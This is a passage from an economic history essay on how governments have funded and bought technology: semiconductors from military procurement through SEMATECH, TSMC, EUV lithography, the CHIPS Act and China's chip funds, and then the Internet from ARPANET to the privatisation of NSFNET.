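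The military's purchasing rules spread technical knowledge between firms more directly. The military required each supplier to find a "second source", another American company that could make an identical part, so that a missile programme would not stop if one maker had production problems or went out of business. Supplying the design was usually not enough, so the original maker also had to share enough about its production process for the copies to match.

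Slomovic finds that many companies thought it useful for more than one firm to make the same product. A new firm with an unusual product could reassure customers by letting a larger company make it too. The new firm could also make another firm's product to earn money while it built a market for its own.

This sharing might have discouraged invention, as Arrow's theory would suggest, but government orders made up for at least part of what inventors lost. A company that gave away some of its knowledge still got a contract large enough to make the invention worthwhile. The same sharing rules might have worked badly in an industry without a customer like the government.

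### New companies in America, old ones in Europe

In 1959 new firms, among them Texas Instruments, Fairchild, Transitron and the company Shockley had founded, received only 22 percent of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63 percent of the industry's sales. Most of the research money went to established makers of electronic components.

The figures show that research contracts and purchases favoured different firms. Officials awarding research contracts had to judge promises, so a company's long record counted for a lot, whereas those buying transistors could test them. The military was also willing to buy from firms that had hardly supplied it before. Officials may have chosen some research contractors badly, but the older firms' research was not necessarily wasted, because knowledge moved easily through licences and second sources, and people moved too. With few exceptions,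 the new semiconductor firms were either start-ups founded by employees of established electronics firms or existing companies, such as Texas Instruments, that expanded from another business.

Universities played a smaller part in semiconductors than in computers, and they sometimes learned from industry, the reverse of the order in the linear model. Stanford sent James Gibbons, a junior faculty member, to Shockley's company to learn how to make silicon devices and bring the techniques back.

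Western European governments spent less, and their defence ministries gave most of their research money and orders to established military suppliers. Mowery quotes a comparison by the economist Franco Malerba, who found that European contracts focused more on research than development and that more of the money went to government and university laboratories. Most of the projects had no connection with a commercial product. Britain was also cutting back its missile and space programmes in the late 1950s, while the United States was expanding its own. Dummer had described the integrated circuit in 1952, but no British customer was going to order as many circuits as the Minuteman or Apollo programmes.

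These differences all favoured the same side, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much each one mattered. Europe might have done better with the same budget if it had bought from new firms, or its orders might have been too small to bring costs down, whichever firms received them.

### Would the chips have come anyway?

Slomovic considers whether government intervention only brought the industry forward by a few years. AT&T would probably have used transistors in telephone exchanges, and computers would eventually have had too many parts to work reliably without some kind of integrated circuit. This seems right, though incomplete. Neither invention depended on a government research contract, and computer makers were buying integrated circuits in quantity by 1965.

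But they began buying after the government had paid for the expensive early production. IBM's decision not to use the new circuits suggests that the commercial market would have developed more slowly without those orders. The size of the delay is a guess, and Bown and Wang (2024) consider the semiconductor industry under-researched despite its prominence. Even a short delay could have mattered internationally, because a country whose firms are further along the learning curve can undersell the others.

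The Bush Center credits defence and space orders with helping American firms dominate the world electronics market for two decades, but doubts that buying goods at a fair price should count as industrial policy. It is hard to settle whether prices in the 1950s were fair. The military paid about double, which looks like a subsidy, but it also demanded tougher and more reliable devices. The government wanted working weapons and spacecraft, and would have had to buy some kind of electronics for them anyway.

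### The Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme

By the 1970s the government no longer had this influence. In 1971 Intel introduced the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on one chip, and the first demand came from makers of electronic calculators. Military buyers wanted chips that could survive heat and radiation and stay in production for as long as a weapon was in service, but commercial manufacturers could make more money elsewhere. According to the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), by 1980 new military products used chip technology that was at least ten years behind the commercial market.

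The Defense Department responded in 1980 with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme. It aimed to give weapons designers chips at least as advanced as commercial ones. Six companies, including IBM, Texas Instruments and Honeywell, won the main development contracts in 1981. Intel stayed out, partly because it feared that security rules would limit what it could sell to other customers.

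Mowery writes that the programme was supposed to last six years and cost slightly more than $200 million, but took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. The starting figure is in some doubt, because GAO (1985), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, gives an original estimate of $339 million. It attributes most of the increase up to then to an expansion of the programme. In 1982, about two years before the contractors were due to finish the first chips, the department added subsidies for improving production and for putting the chips into weapons.

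The chips were late. By December 1984 the contractors had produced only about half of the 29 planned types, and just one contractor had demonstrated its chips in a working prototype on time. By early estimates, each chip would cost about $5,000. The department hoped the new subsidies would cut this to $500 by 1987, but expected it to fall to $1,500 without them.

Getting the chips into weapons proved harder than making them. In 1988 Slomovic could name only one system that was being supplied with them, the F-111D aircraft. Managers of weapons programmes did not want to risk their budgets on untried and expensive parts. In the early 1960s, by contrast, NASA and the Air Force had staked their most important projects on a technology that IBM had turned down.

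The people who ran the programme considered it a success. Their final report lists all 29 of the first chips and nine more advanced ones, along with several weapons that were due to use the technology. It also describes a language for specifying circuit designs, VHDL, which became an international standard. Leonard Weisberg, who had helped to start the programme at the Pentagon, estimated that it made advanced military chips available three to five years early. His estimate is not independent, because he was by then a vice president of Honeywell, one of the main contractors. Mowery's verdict that the programme failed to meet its objectives is too harsh on the engineering but fair on the main aim, which was to catch up with commercial technology. Two years after the programme ended, the Advisory Group on Electron Devices' *DoD Silicon Investment Strategy* (1992) still found the chips in American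 weapons years behind those on the open market.

Market size explains much of the difference from the 1960s. The military accounted for only about 7 percent of the American market for integrated circuits during the VHSIC programme, so even a large subsidy could not make its needs the industry's priority. The Defense Department had paid to distribute Bell's transistor papers in 1951, but in the 1980s it restricted commercial use of VHSIC technology to keep it from the Soviet Union. This made matters worse, because the contractors had invested hundreds of millions of dollars of their own and most of them wanted to earn it back from civilian customers.

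The advisory group, chaired by Jack Kilby, complained that the programme had absorbed almost all of the department's research money for silicon chips. In a report that Kilby warmly endorsed, the group recommended that the military buy nearly all its chips from ordinary commercial production and design special ones only when nothing on the market would do.

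## Chip programmes in Japan, Taiwan, the United States and China since 1976

From 1976, governments returned to the chip industry, mostly because they wanted their own firms to match foreign ones that already made better or cheaper chips. The early American military and space orders had a different aim.

Catching up in a technology is in some ways easier than starting one. The follower knows that the product works and that customers want it, and can often license the process or hire engineers who have run it. That removes much of the uncertainty that Arrow thought discouraged firms from investing. But the leaders are further along the learning curve and can undersell the follower's first chips. Once a country catches up, it has nobody to copy and must choose between untried methods.

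### Japan's joint laboratory

In 1974, under American pressure, Japan fully opened its market to imported integrated circuits, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. News of IBM's Future System, a plan for a new generation of large computers, came the same year. According to Okuyama, president of the Japanese chip company Floadia, the news caused alarm because the plan implied memory chips of about a million bits by 1980, while Japanese firms could expect to reach that size only in 1988. They had just finished a 4,000-bit chip and needed roughly three years for each fourfold increase. IBM cancelled Future System in 1975, but Japan went ahead with its response.

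That response was a joint research project on very large scale integration (VLSI), or fitting many thousands of transistors on one chip. It ran from 1976 to 1980 and brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. METI, the successor to the ministry that sponsored the project, puts the cost at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan gives a total of 110 billion yen, which may include more of the companies' own work.

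The museum's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* describes how the five rivals sent researchers to a single laboratory, where they worked beside staff from a government institute. The companies had good reason to hide their best methods from each other, so the organisers limited the shared research to subjects on which the firms did not compete. Much of it concerned lithography equipment, which prints the circuit pattern on the silicon.

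Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, thinks this choice explains much of the project's success. At the time, the lithography machine almost alone determined how small a pattern could be, so researchers could improve it without redesigning the rest of the factory. Fine patterns also mattered greatly for memory chips, the most attractive new market of the period.

According to METI, Japan's share of the world semiconductor market rose from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988. The ministry also estimates that government subsidies to the participants between 1973 and 1984 were no more than 0.3 to 0.5 percent of their sales. If the project caused the rise, it cost the government little. But such small subsidies also suggest that the companies' own investment accounted for most of the rise, and that the public money mattered mainly because it got rivals to cooperate on equipment.

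Japan tried the same method again when its chipmakers fell behind in the 1990s, but got much less from it. One programme produced 246 patent applications but was little appreciated. Most of its results were meant for equipment makers, who had no direct part in the research. Two later consortia, MIRAI and Selete, worked on new insulating materials for transistors. MIRAI was to choose a material, and Selete was to develop a transistor that used it. Because the best material and the transistor's structure depend on each other, both groups ended up doing much the same research. Although they worked in the same building, their staff learned of each other's results at public seminars.

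Fujimura traces the trouble to a change in the technology. By the 1990s, a change to one manufacturing step affected several others, so Japan could no longer get ahead by improving one machine at a time. Copper wires, for example, conduct better than aluminium ones, but copper is very hard to etch. Manufacturers therefore cut grooves in an insulating layer, fill them with copper and grind off the excess. The copper and the insulator differ in stiffness but have to wear down at the same rate, so the chipmaker, the maker of the grinding machine and the supplier of the insulator need to share what they know.

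### Taiwan's research institute and TSMC

Taiwan's electronics industry was much less advanced when the government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973, and its firms mostly assembled products for foreign companies. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* reports that ITRI began with 400 employees, ten of them with doctorates. Its founder, the economics minister Sun Yun-suan, put it under his own ministry rather than the science council so that it would be accountable for economic results.

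ITRI made a $10 million deal with the American company RCA for chip technology. RCA's process was out of date, as the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* notes, but therefore well tested. It made features 7.5 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), when advanced computers needed chips with features of about 3 microns. RCA also trained 37 engineers from Taiwan in everything from chip design to cost accounting, and they later filled most of the industry's senior posts.

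ITRI then built a demonstration factory to make chips for the world market, mainly for electronic watches. Some officials and Taiwanese-American engineers had opposed the plan because they thought the government should create good conditions for innovation and stay out of manufacturing and sales, according to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024). RCA had already paid for the most expensive part of learning to make chips, so Taiwan could skip it. Within six months of the factory's opening in 1977, about 70 percent of its chips worked, compared with 50 percent at RCA's own plants.

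In 1980 ITRI spun off the factory and key engineers as a company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC). Taiwan then tried to develop VLSI chips of its own. Morris Chang, who had come to ITRI after a long career at Texas Instruments, doubted that these chips could compete. He proposed a company that would only manufacture chips that other firms had designed. Part of his reasoning was that Taiwan owned few patents and most patent disputes concerned circuit designs, so manufacturing was the safest part of the business.

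The result was Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which began production in 1987 in a factory leased from ITRI. TechInsights puts the start-up capital at $48 million. A state development fund provided 48.3 percent (about $23 million) and the Dutch company Philips 27.5 percent. The rest came from Taiwanese companies that "had their arms twisted by the government". Since private investors were so reluctant, the state's money probably displaced little of theirs. Two further rounds in 1988 brought the total to $282 million.

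ITRI also spread knowledge by encouraging its staff to leave. It aimed for about 15 percent to go each year, and most who left joined Taiwanese firms. Conscription helped it replace them, because top graduates could work at ITRI for four years in place of ordinary military service. Few other countries could copy this arrangement.

By 1990 Taiwan's chip firms were strong enough to object to the plans of ITRI, the public research institute that had created them. When ITRI announced a plan to develop more advanced chips, the chairman of UMC, which had itself started as a subsidised spin-off, complained that new ones would compete unfairly. In 1993 the economics ministry ended ITRI's guaranteed annual budget. The handover from public research to firms took about twenty years, and the firms pushed to complete it.

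ITRI and its advisers have done less well in other fields. The National Academies doubt that thirty years of heavy spending on biotechnology have paid off, and a 1993 alliance to make flat screens broke up because its members could not agree on which technology to use. In chips, ITRI had a proven process to buy and an electronics industry ready to use it. Its methods may not work nearly as well without those advantages.

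### SEMATECH

In 1987 American chipmakers, alarmed by Japan's gains, formed a research consortium, SEMATECH, partly in imitation of the VLSI project. Its fourteen founding members owned more than 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had warned that the military depended on the civilian chip industry but no longer bought enough to sustain it. The Defense Department agreed to pay half of SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year. SEMATECH aimed to improve manufacturing, and an early goal was to shrink circuit lines from 0.8 to 0.25 microns wide.

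According to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), each member of SEMATECH paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with sales of $50 million paid 2 percent, and one with sales of $3 billion paid half a percent. Smaller companies complained that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers on loan. Foreign companies could not join, and SEMATECH turned away Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988.

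SEMATECH's founders had planned to share manufacturing know-how, but Mowery reports that this never happened, because the members competed directly in many markets. SEMATECH turned instead to the companies that supplied their machines. It spent less than $30 million on projects with equipment makers in 1989, and about $130 million out of a budget of $233 million in 1991. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that an organisation set up to develop better processes was now handing out cash to equipment companies. The change made sense for the other members, who all needed better machines and could still compete over what they made with them. Members of the VLSI project had also found a shared interest in equipment.

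### Did SEMATECH cause the American recovery?

American chipmakers regained market share in the early 1990s, and many people in the industry gave SEMATECH some of the credit. Mowery attributes much of the improvement to the troubles of Japanese firms and to the growth of South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers, who bought American equipment. Intel contributed about $17 million a year to SEMATECH and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. That is one member's estimate of its own benefit, and Intel was among the largest members.

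Irwin and Klenow asked more narrowly whether membership in SEMATECH made companies spend more or less on research. If the consortium got them to pay for work whose benefits would spread to others, their spending should have risen, and a subsidy could be justified. Spending should have fallen if SEMATECH let members share work that each had been doing separately. In that case, Irwin and Klenow argue, the firms had every reason to set up a consortium without public money.

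A simplified version of their model shows why sharing would reduce spending. Suppose fourteen equal firms each contribute 1 percent of their sales and the government doubles the total. The pool then equals 28 percent of one firm's sales. If each pooled dollar replaces only five cents of a member's own research, every member can cut that research by 1.4 percent of sales (28 × 0.05) and know as much as before. After its 1 percent contribution, each member saves 0.4 percent of sales.

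Irwin and Klenow used records from 71 companies between 1970 and 1993, six of them SEMATECH members. They estimated that membership reduced the members' total research spending by about $300 million a year, which supports the explanation that members shared research.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang rechecked the data and found serious mistakes. The published tables had swapped two sets of results, one estimate was a hundred times too large, and twelve of the 71 companies did not make semiconductors. After correcting these mistakes and extending the data to 1998, they still found that members probably spent somewhat less on research. But the results were imprecise and changed with the choice of companies and statistical method, so the $300 million figure deserves little confidence.

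They also reject the conclusion about subsidies. If two companies split the cost of the early steps, later projects that neither could have justified alone may become worth starting. Even if total spending falls, firms may learn just as much. A study of share prices by John Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise, found that SEMATECH's technical announcements also seemed to help some companies that were not members.

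Federal funding for SEMATECH ended in fiscal 1996, and its members then paid more than they had before, so they clearly found the consortium useful. Their payments are weaker evidence that the subsidy was justified, because they might have paid for such a consortium from the start. The early years were the hardest, though, because SEMATECH had no results to show and had not yet decided what to do. SEMATECH probably helped American equipment makers and made research cheaper for its members, but the case that it rescued the industry is weak.

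### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The most advanced chips now depend on a lithography machine that only the Dutch firm ASML can build commercially. It prints with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) allows much finer patterns than earlier machines could make. Lenses absorb this light, so the machine must use mirrors with many thin coatings. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher in Japan, read about such mirrors and reported the first focused EUV images in 1986, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*.

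Much of the later research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took place at US national laboratories and at companies such as Bell Labs and Intel. In March 1997 EUV LLC, a consortium led by Intel that included Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices, signed an agreement with three Energy Department laboratories to develop the technology for commercial use. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998) told Congress in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* that the agreement had met some opposition. The public had paid for much of the early research, but industry paid the entire cost of later development, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background*.

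The consortium still needed a company to turn the research into a machine for sale, and American toolmakers did not want it to choose a foreign one. Semiconductor Digest's *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question* quotes one executive who predicted the "erosion and ultimate destruction" of the country's lithography business. Another, from Silicon Valley Group, said that choosing a foreign company "would be upsetting". Defenders of the plan replied that a foreign company would have to manufacture in the United States for the first two years.

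ASML joined the EUV-LLC in June 1999, as Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) reported. It promised to open an American research centre and to buy from American suppliers 55 percent of the components for machines sold in the United States. It also brought its own work from a European consortium that, according to ASML's *Making EUV*, it had formed in 1998 with the German optics maker Zeiss and others. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, which had run short of cash.

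Chipmakers began using EUV machines in large-scale production only in about 2019, twenty years after ASML joined. A company had to fund development throughout that time without knowing whether the machine would work well enough to sell. Silicon Valley Group's finances suggest that it could not have done so. A rule against foreign partners might have kept the research in the United States but left the country without a machine.

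American suppliers still make important parts of the EUV machine, which helped Washington persuade the Dutch government to block its export to China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes EUV as the product of decades of collaboration among universities, companies and governments. Because the knowledge had spread so widely, a country that paid for the early research could not be sure of keeping the industry.

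### The CHIPS Act and the government's stake in Intel

During the COVID-19 pandemic, shortages of cheap, older chips stopped production of cars and industrial machinery. US officials were at least as worried about the newest chips, because most of the factories that could make them were in Taiwan, within reach of the Chinese military. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies, along with a tax credit for investment in chip factories.

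In late 2024 the Commerce Department completed awards of up to $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC, $6.2 billion for the memory maker Micron and $4.7 billion for Samsung of South Korea, to be paid as the companies met agreed targets. SEMATECH had turned foreign firms away, but the CHIPS Act paid them to build in America because Congress cared more about where the factories were than about who owned them.

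TSMC began making advanced chips at its first Arizona factory in late 2024. Intel started production with its newest process in the same state in 2025, but postponed the opening of a large site in Ohio to 2030 or later. The subsidies do not fully explain the Arizona factories, because TSMC announced its first one in 2020, two years before the Act, though it probably expected help. The wider aim is still far from being met. In *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, Kreps (2026) wrote in July 2026 that the overwhelming majority of capacity for the most advanced chips was still in Taiwan. Kreps also warns that many weapons rely on old types of chip that nobody makes in quantity any more, a problem that new factories for advanced chips will not solve.

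In August 2025 the US government changed its support for Intel by taking about 10 percent of the company in return for $8.9 billion, most of it grants already awarded under the Act but not yet paid. Intel therefore got little money beyond what it could already expect, while taxpayers gained a share in any recovery. Kreps regards the scale of this intervention as a break with decades of market-oriented policy. Whether the public should own shares in what it funds is disputed, but the state fund that helped to start TSMC in 1987 also took shares in the company.

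A smaller agreement followed in December 2025, when the Commerce Department preliminarily committed up to $150 million to xLight, an American start-up, in return for shares. The company is developing a more powerful light source for EUV machines. If it succeeds, its most likely customers are chipmakers that use ASML's equipment.

### China's funds and the attempt to build an EUV machine

China had been buying shares in its chip companies on a much larger scale since 2014. METI puts China's first national chip fund at 138.7 billion yuan, or $20.6 billion, and the budgets of local funds at about 333 billion yuan in 2017. Chinese chip companies also received ordinary subsidies worth between 1.3 and 4.1 percent of their sales from 2009 to 2017, several times the Japanese rate during the VLSI years. China set up a second national fund of about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third, of 344 billion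 yuan, in May 2024.

METI observes that the Japanese companies earned healthy returns after the VLSI project and that recent Chinese results have been worse. It fears that so much public money will lead to excess capacity. Japan competes with China in this industry, so the ministry is not a neutral judge, but one would expect low returns if the state pays for factories that private investors would not build. Chinese leaders may accept low returns because they want a supply of chips that no foreign government can cut off.

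China cannot follow Taiwan's route to the most advanced chips, because foreign governments restrict the sale of the necessary equipment. It has to recreate machines that Taiwan could have bought, which makes its task more like developing a new technology than catching up. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

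ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, about thirteen years before chipmakers used the technology in large-scale production. The Chinese team may need less time, because it knows which approach worked and includes people who helped to build ASML's machines. But ASML could buy mirrors from Zeiss and other parts from specialist suppliers in several countries, while China has to develop many such suppliers itself.

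## The Internet, 1966 to 1995

The computing office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for expensive computers at universities and contractors across the United States. Robert Taylor, who became the office's director in 1966, worried that it was buying the same resources several times. He proposed a network that would let researchers at one site use a computer at another. The Internet grew out of this plan. The government paid for the main American network until 30 April 1995, when it closed its part and left the business to private carriers.

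### Packet switching and the telephone companies

A telephone call in the 1960s held a line open until somebody hung up. This suited speech but wasted most of the line's capacity when computers used it, because they send data in short bursts. In packet switching, the sending computer cuts a message into small blocks called packets and puts the destination address on each one. Computers at the network's junctions read the address and choose a route, avoiding lines that are busy or broken. The receiving computer reassembles the message.

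A terminal that sends data for two seconds in every hundred leaves a reserved line idle 98 percent of the time. If twenty such terminals share one line instead of each having its own, the line is busy about 40 percent of the time, and packets that arrive together wait briefly in a junction computer's memory.

Paul Baran of RAND studied networks of this kind in the 1960s because he wanted communications that could survive a nuclear attack. A group at Britain's National Physical Laboratory was doing similar work. The National Research Council thinks Baran's research is the likely source of the widespread myth that ARPA built its own network for the same purpose.

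AT&T leased ARPA the lines but took little interest in packet switching. According to Taylor, some Bell Laboratories engineers said in 1967 that "packet switching wouldn't work". They worked on improving voice calls, and they read different journals and attended different conferences from computer scientists. AT&T probably had a commercial reason for caution too, because a method that let twenty customers share one line might have reduced the number of lines it could lease. AT&T was also close to the secure monopolist in Arrow's model, which gains less from an invention than a newcomer would.

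### How ARPA worked

ARPA's computing office had a handful of managers, most of them recruited from universities for about two years. They could define a project, choose who would carry it out and work closely with the researchers. They often asked for short, broad proposals, picked the people they thought best and gave them unusually large sums (Greenstein 2011, *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations*). They seldom used outside reviewers and did not demand a particular invention by a set date. In return, researchers had to attempt ambitious work, share their results and train students. Taylor also held meetings for graduate students from different projects, many of whom later helped expand the network.

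So much discretion could easily have led to favouritism. Greenstein credits senior defence officials with protecting the office from political pressure, and its managers knew enough to judge technical work themselves. The researchers also had to use the network they were building. The people who ran the computers at each site installed a new program only if they found it useful. These conditions may be harder to reproduce than the small staff and flexible contracts, which later agencies have copied.

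### From ARPANET to TCP/IP

IBM and Control Data chose not to bid for the equipment that would run the network, the ARPANET. In December 1968 ARPA gave the contract to Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Massachusetts. BBN adapted a rugged Honeywell minicomputer, the size of a large refrigerator, to handle packets at each site. It delivered the first machine to the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 1969, and three more sites in California and Utah soon followed.

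Sharing computers turned out to matter less than e-mail, which Ray Tomlinson of BBN adapted for the network in 1972. Robert Kahn, who worked on the ARPANET at BBN and later at ARPA, said the agency "would never have funded a computer network in order to facilitate e-mail". This illustrates Nelson's point that nobody can foresee the path a technology will take.

By 1973 ARPA was also paying for experimental networks that used radio and satellites, with different speeds and error rates. Kahn and Vinton Cerf designed a common set of rules, or protocols, to connect them. In the form that came into general use, the Internet Protocol (IP) specifies the format of each packet and its address, so that any network can pass it on. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the sending and receiving computers, where it puts packets in order and resends missing ones. A network could therefore join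 without changing how it worked internally.

Groups at Stanford, BBN and University College London turned the TCP/IP design into working software under ARPA contracts, and the ARPANET adopted it in 1983. ARPA also paid the University of California at Berkeley to build the protocols into its version of Unix, an operating system from AT&T's Bell Laboratories. AT&T, confined to telecommunications by a 1956 antitrust settlement, licensed Unix to universities cheaply. Many computer science departments therefore got the protocols with software they already wanted, and they could read and alter the code.

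Although the technology was open, only ARPA's contractors and some government users could connect to the ARPANET. Kesan and Shah (2001), in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, report that about 120 universities had computer science departments in 1979, but only 15 of the network's 61 sites were at those universities. Businesses could buy a packet service from Telenet, which BBN had set up with ARPA's permission. Researchers without access started their own networks.

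### NSFNET and its ban on commercial traffic

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created in 1950 after a long dispute over Vannevar Bush's proposal, wanted to reach the researchers ARPA had left out. In 1985 the NSF gave ARPA $4 million to connect 40 more colleges and universities. Installation took until 1990, when ARPA was already shutting down the ARPANET, and engineers installed and removed some of the equipment in the same week.

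By then the NSF had its own network, NSFNET, which opened in 1986 to connect five supercomputer centres and an atmospheric research centre. Its first director, Dennis Jennings, made it a general-purpose network and chose TCP/IP, at the time the only suitable protocol that no company owned. The NSF paid for a national backbone of high-speed lines. Regional networks connected to it, and universities connected to the regional networks. The NSF gave the regional networks some start-up money but expected them to raise most of their funding themselves.

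The first backbone carried only 56,000 bits per second and was soon overloaded. In 1987 the NSF considered bids of $40 million, $25 million and $14 million to replace it, and chose the lowest, from Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, with IBM and the telephone company MCI. IBM offered equipment and services worth $10 million, and MCI a discount worth about $5 million. In Frazer's *NSFNET* (1995), Merit's final report, managers say that IBM wanted to learn TCP/IP and MCI wanted experience with data. The new backbone opened in July 1988 at 1.5 million bits per second. Its traffic doubled within a month, and by late 1991 the partners had built a backbone that ran at 45 million.

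The NSF's "acceptable use policy" allowed only traffic that supported research and education. The legal database Lexis could serve law students over the backbone, but not Apple's lawyers. The NSF also encouraged regional networks to sign up businesses, because more customers would lower everyone's costs. The two policies created an opening for private carriers, since companies that joined a regional network still needed another route for their ordinary business traffic.

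Several of the carriers grew out of the subsidised networks. In 1989 two founders of New York's non-profit regional network set up Performance Systems International (PSI), partly because a non-profit could not raise venture capital. In 1991 PSI and two other carriers, UUNET and CERFnet, agreed to exchange traffic, which let their customers communicate without using the public backbone.

### Closing the public backbone

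According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), Stephen Wolff, who ran the NSF's networking division, meant to create the first demand for network services and then withdraw, because he thought it wrong for a government body to compete with viable businesses. He compared the network to campus computing centres, which the NSF had stopped supporting once universities could buy what they needed.

The first attempt at a transition went badly. In September 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI formed a non-profit company, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), to run the backbone. The NSF allowed only ANS to sell commercial access over the same cables, and did not announce this for almost a year. ANS at first refused to connect with its rivals on their standard terms, and the rivals complained to Congress. The NSF's inspector general later found that officials had hardly documented the decision and that nobody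 had reviewed it.

The NSF was more open about the next step. In June 1992 it published a draft plan for a network with several competing backbones, and received more than 240 pages of comments. Congress relaxed the ban on commercial traffic the same year. The final plan had four main parts:

- Telephone companies would run exchange points in or near New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco, where carriers could pass traffic to one another.
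- A "routing arbiter" would maintain the shared records that told carriers where to send packets.
- The NSF would pay regional networks to buy service from commercial carriers, with the subsidy falling to nothing over four years.
- MCI would run a new, faster network for a small group of researchers.

A new method of directing traffic, the Border Gateway Protocol, made competing backbones possible. The older method assumed a single central backbone. Engineers from IBM, Merit and the network equipment maker Cisco had begun developing the replacement, which worked with any number of backbones.

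The regional networks missed the original deadline of October 1994, but all had moved to commercial carriers by April 1995. When the backbone closed, it served 50,766 networks in 93 countries, up from 217 networks in July 1988.

Greenstein concludes that such a transfer does not happen by itself when a technology is ready, and that officials must notice the opportunity and work at it. Kesan and Shah accept that privatisation was right but think the NSF managed it poorly. The NSF did not require large carriers to exchange traffic with small ones on equal terms, so a few companies could keep newcomers out and charge more. The Internet spread despite weak competition, and the share of American households online rose from 19 percent in 1997 to 42 percent in 2000, but prices might have been lower if the NSF had required equal terms. The closure also made the market harder to study. The National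 Academies' *The Unpredictable Certainty* (1997) points out that it ended the only public traffic statistics for a large American backbone.

### What the government and the carriers spent

The public cost depends on what one counts. The amounts below overlap, so they should not be added together.

| Public spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA's computing office, all projects | 1963–1986 | about $500 million |
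| NSF payments for the Merit backbone | 1987–1995 | $57.9 million |
| State of Michigan's contribution to the backbone | 1987–1995 | $5 million |
| NSF's whole networking programme | about 1985–1995 | about $200 million |
| Networking by states, public universities and other federal bodies | NSFNET years | perhaps more than $2 billion |

ARPA's total includes much work unrelated to networks, some of it unsuccessful, and Greenstein knows of no precise estimate for the Internet's share. Kesan and Shah repeat the last figure, a rough one, from others. If it is even approximately right, universities and public bodies spent far more on joining the network than the NSF did on building it.

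The carriers' later investment is harder to isolate, because the same cables carried telephone calls and television, but their revenue gives some idea of the scale. By Greenstein's figures, American households and businesses paid about $5.6 billion for dial-up and cable access in 1998 and $39 billion for all wired access in 2006. The yearly totals add up to roughly $208 billion, about a thousand times what the NSF spent on its networking programme. Private investors also took large losses. In the late 1990s more firms entered the market than demand could support, and many carriers with heavy debts failed after 2000.

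### The Web and the browser

The Internet had 16 million users in 1995, according to *Happy Birthday, Backbone* (Kende, 2015), and most people had little reason to join it. The World Wide Web gave them a reason. Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau developed it at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund, to help physicists find one another's documents. Each document has a unique address, and when a reader selects a link, the browser program fetches the document at the link's address. CERN released the system in 1991 and gave up its rights to the software in 1993, so nobody had to pay to set up a website.

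Early browsers were awkward to use. In 1993 Marc Andreessen and colleagues at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois released Mosaic, which showed pictures with the text and let people navigate by pointing and clicking. The centre was one of the five that NSFNET had been built to connect. Andreessen left to help found Netscape, whose browser quickly replaced Mosaic. The company's sales passed $530 million in 1997. Microsoft based its first browser on licensed Mosaic code.

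Public laboratories produced both the Web and the first popular browser, and in each case the employer had wanted a tool for scientists. A large company grew out of Mosaic in about two years, far less time than commercial carriers took to follow the ARPANET, because the network already existed and a browser cost little to copy.

### Minitel and OSI

Governments also backed two rival systems, one of which was France's Minitel. The state telephone administration launched it nationally in 1982 and lent households a small screen and keyboard free of charge, at first to replace the printed directory. Private firms sold train tickets, banking and chat services through Minitel, and the administration collected the charges on the telephone bill and passed on a share. By the mid-1990s there were more than six million terminals, and Minitel had long had a way to charge small sums, which Internet firms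 struggled to do for years.

But Minitel, which closed in 2012, used terminals that could not run new software, and firms reached customers on the telephone administration's terms. An American student with a connected computer could write a new service and offer it to the whole Internet without asking permission. France had also funded a research network, Cyclades, whose design influenced TCP/IP. The government cut off the network's funding in the late 1970s, while the telephone administration built a packet network that it could control.

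Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was a set of protocols that international committees began to write in the late 1970s. European governments supported it, and from 1990 the US government required its agencies to ask for OSI when they bought network equipment. A commentary published on CircleID, a website about Internet policy, blames OSI's defeat partly on the White House, which withdrew support after Al Gore became vice president. This is unlikely to have been the main cause, because Frazer reports that most campus networks already used TCP/IP by 1986.

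The OSI committees tried to agree on complete standards before many people had used them, and their members represented companies and telephone administrations with conflicting interests. The people improving TCP/IP had been using it daily for years. The American purchasing rule failed, much like the Pentagon's attempt to spread Ada, because buyers already had something that worked.

### Would private networks have done the same?

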